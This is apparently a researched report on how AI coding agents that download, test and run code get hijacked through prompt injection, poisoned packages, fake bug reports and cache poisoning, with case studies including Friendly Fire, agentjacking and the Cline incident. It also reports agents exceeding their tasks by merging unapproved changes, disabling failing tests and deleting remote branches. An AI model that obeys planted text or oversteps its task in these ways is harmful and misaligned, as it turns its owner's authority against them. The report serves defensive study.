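# Hijacked and installed AI agents: automated downloading, testing and running of code, and how much autonomy to allow

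## How an AI agent downloads, tests and runs code

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next request. Companies now give agents routine jobs in software and security, and many of these jobs consist mainly of downloading code that strangers wrote, installing, testing and running it, and reporting the results. An attacker can use the same steps by hijacking someone else's agent, installing one on someone else's machine or running their own. An agent can also do damage without an attacker if it goes beyond what its owner intended.

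Defenders still have good reasons to use agents. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a tool at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, that found over 100 verified high-severity flaws in two days during an investigation into stolen company code. The tool is a chain of agents. The first maps the code, and a person reviews the map before the others start. Later agents list the places where a user's input enters the program, gather the checks that apply there and propose possible flaws, and several more debate each proposal. A consultant then tries to reproduce each remaining flaw and discards any that can't be reproduced. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot by Microsoft and GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. After people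 checked the results, thousands of raw AI findings were reduced to 99 private reports for six projects.

### The loop, and the software around the model

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, the company's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder it is working in and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, which may be after hundreds of calls. One of the tools lets the model write down a plan and revise it as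 results come in.

A model on its own only produces text. The agent framework, which vendors often call a harness, supplies everything else. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent as the system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment, a definition that fits any vendor's product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, lists what its own framework supplies, including file access, the ability to run commands, permission checks, memory, and the loop that calls the model. The framework may also load skill files, which are packages of instructions for particular tasks that anyone, including an attacker, can write.

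That environment is usually somebody's computer, and the agent usually works there under that person's account. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that its user could. It doesn't need its own account and has none unless someone sets one up. The agent therefore usually acts with the developer's authority, and the consequences depend on what else the developer's account can reach.

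### One job: is the new version safe to adopt?

Suppose a company's web application uses an open-source library, and the library's maintainers publish a new version. A developer asks an agent to check whether the new version is safe to adopt and, if so, to prepare the change. Agents now do this kind of work routinely. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts are now assignable to AI agents for remediation* (2026) announced that users could assign an agent a warning about a vulnerable library and get back a proposed fix. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that coding agents perform version updates more often than people do (25.5 against 15.8 percent). When adding or updating a library, agents choose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46 percent of cases, more often than people do.

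The agent starts by reading the release notes, the list of changes and perhaps a discussion among users. All of this text comes from outside, and not all of it is from the maintainers, because anyone can post in a public discussion. The agent needs almost no authority to read, but its process is already running with the developer's authority.

Next the agent chooses a version, often a stale one. *YUL* (2026) presents a system that looks up each library in the public registry and blocks every version except the latest. When agents had chosen a stale version, the system moved them to the latest release in 39 of 42 runs with Anthropic's Opus and 52 of 54 with DeepSeek. Asking for the latest version in a prompt cannot enforce this. But the latest release is also the one that the fewest people have examined, and a poisoned release is always new at first. The package manager pnpm therefore makes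 users wait 24 hours by default before they can install a new release, a rule in place since April 2026, as Robert notes on his blog. For the developer, the waiting period seems the better default, except when the new version fixes a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting.

The agent then downloads the library and every other package the library needs, mostly written by people the developer has never heard of. The agent uses the developer's network connection, and possibly a key to the company's private package store. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents and found that they follow installation instructions in a project's documentation without questioning the package names, sources or versions. The same models recognised the attack when asked to look for one, which is an argument for building that check into the framework as a fixed step before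 any install.

After installing the library (discussed below), the agent runs the application's tests. These execute the library's code on the machine with the developer's rights and access to any passwords or keys the tests need. The output goes back into the prompt. Passing tests are evidence that the application still works, but only weak evidence that the new code is safe, since a malicious library can do harm and still return correct results.

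Tests can also mislead when the agent edits code to work with the new version. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs and often added guard code that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. The sample was small and chosen for difficulty, so the result is probably weak evidence about easy version changes.

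A security scanner then compares the new version with lists of known vulnerabilities and searches the code for suspicious patterns. At least part of its report is also outside text, because scanners quote the code they examine. The agent may act on the report and scan again. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes that cycle for flaws in a project's own code. The agent explores the files, writes a fix, reruns the scanner, iterates if necessary and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change for someone to review. Writing the fix typically takes two to four minutes.

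The library job ends the same way, with a report or a draft pull request. Opening a pull request requires a different kind of authority, because the agent uses a token, a digital key that lets a program act for a person or project. Colleagues who trust that person then see what the agent writes. If the token also permits merging, only a rule requiring the agent to wait stops it from changing the company's product on its own judgement.

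### Why downloading is often running

For a long time, installing a package with npm, the main package manager for JavaScript, could run code as well as copy files. A package could include an install script, and npm automatically ran these scripts for the library the developer had asked for and for all its direct and indirect dependencies. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *npm's defaults are bad* that hardly any packages need install scripts. Most that do use them to compile parts written in C or C++.

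Nesbitt's example is an attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript library. The attacker added a hostile package to the dependencies of a compromised axios release. That package's install script ran automatically on machines that installed the release and gave them a remote-access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control a computer. An agent that downloaded the release by installing it, planning to inspect the code afterwards, would have run the attacker's script before the inspection.

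npm changed this in July 2026. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that from version 12 the scripts of dependencies no longer run unless the project explicitly allows them. Robert counts it as the first break with the old behaviour in sixteen years, and adds that a project's own scripts still run. Two rival package managers had moved earlier: pnpm in January 2025, and Bun, which also blocks the scripts by default. So the claim that install scripts run by themselves now needs a date and a version number. It holds for machines with an older npm, and for packages that somebody has put on the allowed list.

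When agents install packages, it matters who approves the install scripts. In the procedure that GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes, a developer lists the blocked scripts, approves the packages they trust, and saves the approvals in the project's configuration, where colleagues can see them. But the developer gives approval by running a command, so an agent that can run anything its user can run can also approve a script. A team that wants a person to decide has to require that in the agent's permission settings.

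Even with install scripts off, the library's code runs soon after the download, when the test run loads it, and it has much the same access that an install script would have had. The new default gives the agent, or the person behind it, time to inspect the files before then, but one of them still has to do so.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Hostile text, unlike hostile code, works only if the model follows it, and attackers can often get the model to do so. In a prompt injection, an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker controls the model's input, from an indirect form, in which the attacker plants text in documents, search results or tool responses that the agent retrieves. The library job is exposed to the indirect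 form at nearly every step, from reading the release notes to reading error messages from the tests.

The loop creates this weakness by adding tool results to the same growing prompt that holds the owner's instructions. Codex gives each item a role that indicates how much weight it should have, with the system's instructions ranked above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. These roles influence the model but don't force it to follow the ranking. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places the blind spot at the boundary between trusted internal instructions and untrusted outside data, where an attacker can hide commands. Manipulating a chatbot's prompt would produce a wrong answer, but when the model has tools, according to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), it causes incorrect actions, which the agent carries out with its user's privileges.

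Security researchers had a name for this problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that translates source code into something a machine can run) had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions instead, so the compiler overwrote the billing information.

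Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler's mixed authority rather than to any particular line of code. The compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for each file. A confused deputy is a program that someone can trick into using authority they don't have themselves. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both names a file and carries the right to write to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which the user didn't have.

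The agent in the library job is the same kind of deputy, because it has the developer's authority to change the project and reads text from people who lack that authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences between the agent's case and the compiler's. First, the agent's decision procedure is probabilistic and depends on the prompt, so the same input can give different results. Second, the agent's authority passes through a chain of people, agents and services, whereas Hardy's case involved one program and one operating system. Third, the hostile request arrives as content in a document or a tool's response, whereas in Hardy's case it was an explicit call.

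In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which is a read-only task. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent, which handles finance, without telling it that the task is read-only. The second agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The payment service correctly verifies the caller's identity but has no way to detect that text in a stranger's email prompted the call.

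Hardy's remedy partly applies to AI agents. No text can make an agent use a payment service it has no reference to, or a software-publishing token it doesn't hold. But when the job requires a powerful permission, the model still has to decide when to use it, based on a prompt that an attacker may have helped to write.

### A script stops where an agent tries again

A team could do much of the library job with a fixed script that fetches the new version, installs it, runs the tests and the scanner, and stops if anything fails. Someone can read the script beforehand and know every command it might issue. But new versions often break things, and when the script stops, a person has to do the rest.

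An AI agent interprets an error message and keeps working, whereas a script halts whatever the message says. Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a short repair in which an agent runs the tests, sees three failures, reads the two relevant files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. This persistence is useful to the owner, but it extends to obstacles that somebody put there on purpose. When a permission check refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as another result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Nobody can list the agent's commands in advance, and Zhang and colleagues add that a sequence of actions may do serious damage even though each one looks harmless.

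Owners therefore limit the agent from outside in two ways, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes. Permission settings determine which actions the agent may take without asking, while a sandbox limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach, regardless of who approved the action. By default, Codex may write only in its working folder and has no network access. Claude Code now usually starts with automatic approval, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *Permission modes* warns that this does not guarantee safety. By default, the classifier blocks "downloading and executing code" but allows the agent to install packages that the project already declares, although installing a package can involve both. The cloud version of Codex installs packages in a setup phase that has access to the network and the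 project's secrets. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent offline. This keeps the secrets from a hijacked agent, but hostile code that ran during setup could read them and send them out over the network. A sandbox may also not cover every tool. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers the tool that runs commands, and that tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

### Four situations

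This chain can lead to harm in four ways, which differ in whose agent it is, whose aim the agent pursues and whose authority it uses.

Hijacking an agent means making it pursue an attacker's aim with the authority its owner gave it. In the library job, a sentence planted in the release notes might lead the company's agent to use its credentials to send company data to a stranger. The owner can do a lot to prevent this by limiting what the agent can access and by keeping untrusted text away from the steps where the agent can do harm.

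Here, installing an agent means putting one on a machine without the machine owner's informed consent. The new version of the library might do this through an install script. The agent could be a well-known product that many people choose to run, but on this machine only the attacker chose it. It starts with the rights of whichever account ran the installation. The company cannot have configured safeguards for an agent it does not know it has, so it needs defences that work earlier, during installation.

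An attacker may also run their own agent, on their own machines and through their own account with a model provider. The victim then can't restrict the agent by changing its permission settings. The agent gains access to the victim's systems by stealing a password or breaking in. The model provider can refuse service or cut off the account if it notices. Otherwise, the victim depends on the same defences that would stop a human intruder.

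In the remaining situation, there is no attacker, but the agent exceeds its task. For example, it merges an update when asked only for an opinion on the new version, or disables a failing test so that the run will pass. One past entry in Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour concerns the deletion of remote branches, which are copies of a project's work on a shared server. To guard against such overreach, the classifier in Claude Code by default blocks merging a pull request that no human has approved and disabling tests that guard security. An agent can also exceed its task because it has lost an instruction. When a conversation outgrows the model's limit, the framework replaces the older part with a summary, which can omit an instruction such as "don't push".

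An agent that exceeds its task and one that an attacker has hijacked may leave the same trace in a company's logs: a genuine account, a valid token and a command that the settings allowed. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know what the agent read before it acted, so a company that records only its agents' commands may not be able to tell whether it was attacked.

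## Agents that ran hostile code while checking or repairing software

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI and public policy, showed that an agent that checks code for danger can be turned against its user by what it reads. They asked Claude Code and Codex to test the security of an open-source library that contained a hostile program, and both agents ran the program. This hijacking attack, which they called Friendly Fire, required no password or account on the machine.

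### The Friendly Fire test

The library was a copy of geopy, which Python programs use to look up map coordinates. The researchers added a hostile program, compiled into machine code that people can't read as ordinary text. They also added material that made the program look harmless, and a passage in the documentation that presented running it as a normal part of testing the project. Nothing in geopy's own code used the program. The researchers left explicit commands to the agent out of the passage because they expected the models to recognise one as an attack.

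The researchers then asked the agent, in one sentence, to perform security testing on the folder. The agent explored the files, read the documentation and examined the program. It judged that the program was safe and that the task called for running it, then ran it without asking the user. An attacker who gets this far can run commands on the user's machine. The researchers did not try to gain further privileges or reach other machines.

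The AI Now Institute tested four versions of Claude Code (2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199) with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and one version of Codex (0.142.4) with GPT-5.5. The agents had no plugins or special configuration and ran with automatic approval, so they asked the user only about actions that a classifier flagged as risky. The researchers say they repeated the attacks "numerous times, with success", but they give neither the number of runs nor a success rate, so the test doesn't show how often the attack fails on these four models.

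Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and changed nothing for the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the official geopy project. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the hostile program did not match its supposed source code. Both models ran the program anyway, and the classifier didn't stop it. Either finding should have made the agent stop, or at least check with the user, because the user had asked it to look for such problems.

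According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack works only if the agent can run commands, is reviewing code that its user does not control, and has automatic approval on. In July users had to turn on automatic approval themselves. Claude Code now usually starts with it on, so more users meet this condition than when the researchers published. In the tested setup, the program also ran directly on the host machine without a sandbox. The Hacker News knew of no attacker who had used the method.

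With a stricter permission setting, the agent would have asked before running the program. But the user would have seen a request to run what looked like a security check during a security check they had ordered. The AI Now Institute doubts that people in a hurry would refuse, and cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests. One of its main sources is a review in a medical informatics journal, so the support for this case is indirect. The doubt still seems reasonable, especially about developers with no security training.

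### How realistic the test was

Milanov and Khlaaf had two kinds of attacker in mind. The first is a library's maintainer. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, added an instruction for AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not. The second is an outsider who alters a library that people trust (a supply-chain attack). Attackers did this to PyTorch Lightning, a machine-learning library, in April.

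The second kind matters more for the library job in the previous section. Some companies update libraries automatically, and a company worried about poisoned releases might have an agent vet each update first. With a library like the altered geopy, the vetting itself would set off the attack, perhaps with nobody watching. If the company adopted the update without running any of its tests or scripts, the hostile program would remain unused on the disk, because geopy never called it.

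Evidence emerged in September that agents inside companies run strangers' code. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers registered a handful of unclaimed package names and published packages under them that contacted the researchers' server when run. The first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and from startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these records showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

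This fits the laboratory finding in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that agents follow installation instructions without questioning package names. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research had not responded to requests for comment when the account appeared. The experiment shows that an attacker could have reached these companies in place of the researchers. It doesn't show that any of the agents were doing a security review at the time, or that their classifiers had judged the packages safe.

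### Two attacks on agents that were fixing errors

An agent can encounter hostile code without looking for it. In two demonstrations from June 2026, the attacker supplied the fix for something the agent was trying to repair.

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a software project built by 0DIN that looked normal but would not start until someone ran a setup step. 0DIN is a Mozilla project that pays people to find flaws in AI systems. A developer asked Claude Code to get the software working. The agent installed what the software required, tried to use it, got an error message that named the setup step, and ran that step. The step fetched a hostile instruction from outside and carried it out, which gave the attacker remote control of the machine under the developer's account. The developer saw only a couple of routine messages.

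Hall and Engelbrecht say that no scanner would catch the hostile instruction and no human reviewer would see it, because it was never part of the project. That is true of the instruction, but probably too strong a claim about the attack as a whole. The script that fetched and executed outside material was in the project, and a careful reviewer could object to it without knowing what it would fetch. The agent ran the setup step as ordinary error recovery. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user what a setup step will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything the script fetches. Restricting network access during setup would probably also have stopped this attack.

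Hall and Engelbrecht don't name the model or the permission setting, or say how many times they ran the demonstration. The demonstration is best read as an example of how the attack can work. 0DIN also uses the post to promote its own security products.

Many companies use Sentry, a service that collects error reports from their applications. To send a report, an application needs only a public key, which companies place in their websites' code by design. An outsider can copy the key and send a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, which the company calls "agentjacking". The false reports contained a supposed solution, formatted so that an agent could not tell it from Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix the open errors, the agent read the report and ran the attacker's package with the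 developer's access rights.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports that Tenet had an 85 percent success rate with popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets. The article doesn't say whether the 85 percent is a share of agents, attempts or targets. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations that it calls exposed because they had a valid key through which an outsider could send a report. This is not a count of hijacked agents, and an organisation whose developers never connect an agent to Sentry would be included without being at risk from this attack.

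Tenet concludes that the attack can now be caught only at the agent's runtime. The company specialises in the security of AI agents, so it has an interest in both that conclusion and the large numbers. Still, the route it describes is simple and doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Anyone could write to a channel that agents treated as advice from a trusted service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that telling the agents in their prompt to ignore untrusted data did not prevent the attack. The missing safeguard was a step that reliably separated Sentry's own text from text sent by strangers before either reached the model.

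### How often agents run files they have not read

None of these demonstrations gives a usable failure rate. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a benchmark called OS-BLIND. It tests computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Two experts wrote its 300 tasks by hand, each starting with an everyday request that sounds harmless. The danger comes from what the agent encounters during the task or from the effects of its actions. For example, an agent fails if it enters the user's password on a fraudulent website, but not if it only opens the site.

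Each agent tried every task three times on a virtual machine and failed the task if it did harm in any attempt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 73.0 percent of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus failed 48.0 percent. Most of the other agents failed more than 90 percent. The agents did much less harm when the researchers made the requests openly malicious.

Two of the twelve categories are close to the cases above.

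| Category | Tasks | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 13 | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Malware deployment | 32 | 50.0% | 28.1% |

The code-injection tasks include projects with documentation and a setup script. Both models read and trusted the documentation, and neither ever opened a setup script before running it. They differed by only one task (10 failures against 9), which is too small a difference to show which is safer. The gap is wider on the malware tasks, at 16 failures against 9. When the malware came as an email attachment, Opus often opened the file first and found signs of what it did, whereas Sonnet inspected it too superficially or too late. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus inspects a suspicious file when it stands alone but not when it is part of a professional-looking project. If that is right, an attacker has good reason to hide a hostile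 file in such a project, as both 0DIN and the AI Now Institute did.

These rates count a task as failed if any of three attempts went wrong, so they are higher than the rates for a single attempt. Opus failed 144 tasks at least once and 89 of those in all three attempts, so its failure rate for a single attempt was between 36 and 42 percent. That is still high for requests that sound harmless, but the tasks were designed to contain a danger, and the rate across a normal working day would be far lower.

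When the Claude models refused a task in the benchmark, they nearly always did so at the first step. After that they rarely reconsidered, even if harmful material was still in front of them. This is a problem for repair jobs, in which the dangerous step typically comes after a string of ordinary ones. In the 0DIN demonstration, the agent read the project, installed its requirements and met an error before it ran anything hostile.

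Dividing work among several agents made them more likely to carry out harmful tasks. In one task, Sonnet working alone recognised a fraudulent email and refused to run the attached script, but it downloaded and ran the script when a coordinating agent had split the job into small steps. On a set of 43 tasks, Ding and colleagues gave Sonnet the list of small steps instead of the user's original request, and its failure rate rose from 27.9 to 79.1 percent. Each step looked harmless, and Sonnet could not infer the overall purpose from them. In a separate test on 80 tasks, the coordinating agent blocked 15 when it had to delegate each job whole, but only 5 when it delegated in steps of two actions. Many security tools also divide work among agents, which is a reason to tell each agent the purpose of the whole job as well as its own part.

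The OS-BLIND rates may not hold for the agents in the Friendly Fire test, because the tested Claude models date from late 2025 and clicking through a desktop is different from working in a command line. The models in OS-BLIND ran setup scripts without reading them, so a rule that agents must inspect a file before running it would help there. The rule would not have stopped Friendly Fire, where the agents examined the hostile program before running it.

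### Can a better model fix this?

The AI Now Institute believes that developers cannot fix the weakness in the model itself. It argues that language models can't distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions because of their architecture, so some variation of the attack will always work. Tenet Security also calls the flaw a limitation of the models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, another vendor, agrees that it is "not a defect that can be trained away".

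This claim is well supported for current models. One set of files worked unchanged on four models from two companies, which suggests that the models share a weakness, but it can't show that every future model will share it. Milanov and Khlaaf give no success rates, so readers can't tell whether Opus 4.8 ran the program less often than Sonnet 4.6 did. That comparison would be a natural first test of whether newer models are getting safer.

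Some evidence points the other way. Claude Code stopped the crude jqwik instruction. Opus failed fewer OS-BLIND tasks than Sonnet, especially those with fake pop-up windows (44 percent for Opus, 94 percent for Sonnet), where Opus could work out that a dialog had not come from the browser. Defences added around the model also helped somewhat. When Ding and colleagues told Opus in its standing instructions to identify and refuse harmful actions, it failed half of 50 tasks that it had previously failed in all three attempts. On the same tasks, a monitoring system called MirrorGuard reduced the failures of a much weaker model, EvoCUA-8B, from 100 to 24 percent. But with MirrorGuard the agent also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, which few companies would accept.

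It's also not clear that Friendly Fire depends on confusing data with instructions. Honest projects often recommend scripts in their documentation, and an agent that never followed such advice could not set up most software. Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its source, so it had the information it needed, but it drew the wrong conclusion. Better training could plausibly correct that. But Milanov and Khlaaf believe that they could disguise the program further and remove the warnings, which would leave even a model with better judgement with less evidence.

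Even when developers measure a high resistance rate for a model, an attack on many agents can still succeed. Suppose a model resists 99 of every 100 attempts. If 100 companies each have an agent check the same poisoned library, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agent runs the hostile program is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The AI Now Institute points out that an attacker can also question a model about planted files and then change whatever it flags. A rate measured on a fixed set of known attacks would then be too optimistic. High resistance reduces the number of victims and makes more work for attackers, but it doesn't justify letting an agent with valuable credentials run strangers' code.

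Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise in its documentation, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offer automatic approval only as a safer alternative to running an agent without any checks. The AI Now Institute informed both companies of its findings, although this kind of attack falls outside their disclosure policies. Anthropic had earlier released three patches in six months against attacks that used configuration files. These product changes could work because the agent can ask the user before it trusts a configuration file. Friendly Fire used ordinary documentation, which an agent reviewing a project can hardly avoid reading.

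The institute's claim is probably too strong if it means that no model will ever handle such attacks well. But the evidence supports the weaker claim that defenders can't rely on the model alone, and the vendors who comment on it agree.

### Isolating the review

The AI Now Institute advises against using any agent on untrusted data if the agent can run arbitrary code or reach a security-critical environment, which includes the machine it runs on. For cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure, it advises organisations not to use such agents at all. Mahammadli disagrees in Infosecurity Magazine. He blames a common setup in which one process handles untrusted data, can run commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier as a guardrail. He would separate these powers and keep using AI for defence.

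Mahammadli's advice seems more useful for most companies. A team can run the review on a disposable machine that holds no passwords or keys and has no route to the company's network. A hijacked agent can still run the hostile program, but there is little for it to steal. The AI Now Institute objects that sandboxes have flaws of their own, and cites two disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. But the institute's test did not attempt an escape, and the attack is harder if the attacker needs a second flaw to get out. The objection matters more for a power station than for a company that makes web applications, because an escape could do far more damage at a power station.

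Even when an agent runs in isolation, its clean report on a stranger's code is weak grounds for trusting that code. The institute also warns against using an agent's output to inform security decisions when the agent has read untrusted data. In a separate check during the institute's test, Milanov and Khlaaf asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they saw any attempted prompt injection in the altered geopy, and neither model found any. An agent on an isolated machine could give the same answer, and the company might then install the library where its real credentials are. Reproducing each reported flaw, as Mandiant's consultants do, catches false alarms but not flaws that a deceived agent fails to report.

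## The Cline case: a hijackable agent and an agent installed without consent

In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding agent that developers run in a code editor or from the command line. Everyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a different AI agent that they had not asked for. For seven weeks, until it fixed the problem on 9 February, the Cline project had been running a third agent that anyone with a GitHub account could hijack. The attacker probably hijacked that agent in order to install OpenClaw on users' machines, as many accounts say, but nobody has proved the link.

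### The sorting agent and the unanswered report

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort issues, the bug reports and requests that members of the public post on the project's GitHub page. Each new issue started an automated job in which Claude Opus 4.5 read the issue, looked through the code and responded. The agent could read and edit files, search the web and run commands on the temporary machine GitHub provided for the job.

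Within days, security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that the title of each issue went straight into Claude's prompt. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how an attacker could write an instruction into the title and have Claude carry it out. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January (with a message to Cline's chief executive) and 7 February, but received only a ticket number.

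Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) confirms that the company did not address Khan's report until he went public. Publishing a working attack before there is a fix puts users at risk, but private reporting had achieved nothing in 39 days, and Cline later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

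### How a sorting job could lead to publishing rights

The sorting job looked harmless because Cline had restricted its GitHub permissions. It could read the code and write on issues, but not change the code. The only secret it could access directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account.

The tools were much broader than the permissions. The agent needed only to label issues and write replies, but it could also run arbitrary commands. In Khan's test, the planted instruction led Claude to install a package, whose install script ran before Claude could inspect it. From then on, the attacker's code controlled the temporary machine without needing Claude to follow any further instructions.

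The next weakness was a shared cache, where a build pipeline stores downloaded libraries so that it doesn't have to fetch them again for each job. On GitHub, any job that runs on a project's main branch can write to the same cache, even if it isn't configured to use one. Code running in the sorting job could therefore replace the stored libraries with altered copies. Cline's real releases didn't use the cache, but the job that published nightly test releases did, and it would have run the altered libraries.

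That nightly job held tokens for publishing Cline on npm and on two marketplaces for editor extensions. Cline had separate tokens for test releases, but anyone who stole them could also publish a real release. The marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, and the same publisher owned the test and real extensions. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published its test and real versions under the same package name.

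Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve real releases, but a thief with a token could publish outside Cline's release process, where that rule didn't apply. Nobody at Cline had decided to give the sorting agent publishing rights, and a reviewer who looked only at the agent's own permissions would not have found them.

### A live token and an unauthorised release

After removing the agent on 9 February, Cline began replacing its publishing tokens. This worked for both marketplaces, but for npm, someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

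Cline had another chance to catch the mistake on 10 February, when an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and found no unauthorised releases. Trying the old npm token would have shown that it still worked.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The main program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. The only changes were a new version number and an added install script that fetched OpenClaw.

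StepSecurity, a company that monitors package releases, flagged the version 14 minutes later. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that it came from a user account, while earlier releases came from Cline's automated pipeline. It also lacked a provenance attestation, a signed record that links a package to its source code and build. At 11:23 a.m., about eight hours after the bad version appeared, Cline released a clean one and marked the bad one as deprecated.

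StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the release. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) puts the package's normal traffic at 418,545 downloads in 30 days, or roughly 4,650 in eight hours. Ordinary installations therefore account for the whole figure, and the publisher didn't need to lure anyone. Automated build systems also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, so fewer than 4,000 people probably received the release. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's threat researchers saw a small but noticeable rise in OpenClaw installations that day, which is independent evidence that the install script worked on real machines but doesn't show how many.

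The damage could have spread much further through Cline's editor extension, because Cline had recently celebrated five million installations and editors can update extensions automatically. But the marketplace tokens no longer worked by then, and Cline's audit found no unauthorised version of the extension.

### Did the attacker come in through the sorting agent?

Khan describes reproducing only the first step of the route, which is less than some retellings suggest. He ran the sorting agent in his own copy of Cline's project, with his own Anthropic key, and got Claude to execute his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. For the remaining steps, he relied on Cline's published job settings and his experience with the same cache technique in other projects. Rizwan accepts that the whole route was possible, so there is little reason to doubt it.

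Evidence also suggests that someone tried the attack on Cline itself. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, investigated the case with Raptor, an AI tool built on Claude Code, and recovered deleted activity from a public archive of GitHub events. On 28 January, an unknown account opened an issue on Cline's real project, with a title that closely copied one of Khan's tests. The account closed the issue five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test copy had been public, so the account's owner could have read the attack there twelve days before Khan announced it.

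Cline's nightly release jobs then failed strangely between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched a trace left by a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published for security research. He concluded that someone had apparently poisoned the cache and might have used his tool. He considered the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it.

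The link between the January account and the February release is the weakest part of the story. Bargury claims "high confidence" that the same person was responsible for both. But *Claude Code transcript* (2026), the record of his working sessions, contains a draft from the day before that lists this as an open question and raises the possibility that a third party obtained the stolen tokens. The published report adds that the account had tried a different attack on a New Relic test project shortly before. This supports Bargury's view that its owner was hunting for bugs, but it doesn't connect the account to the npm token. Bargury also says he couldn't recover the script the January attack was meant to run, although a list at the end of his report marks it as recovered.

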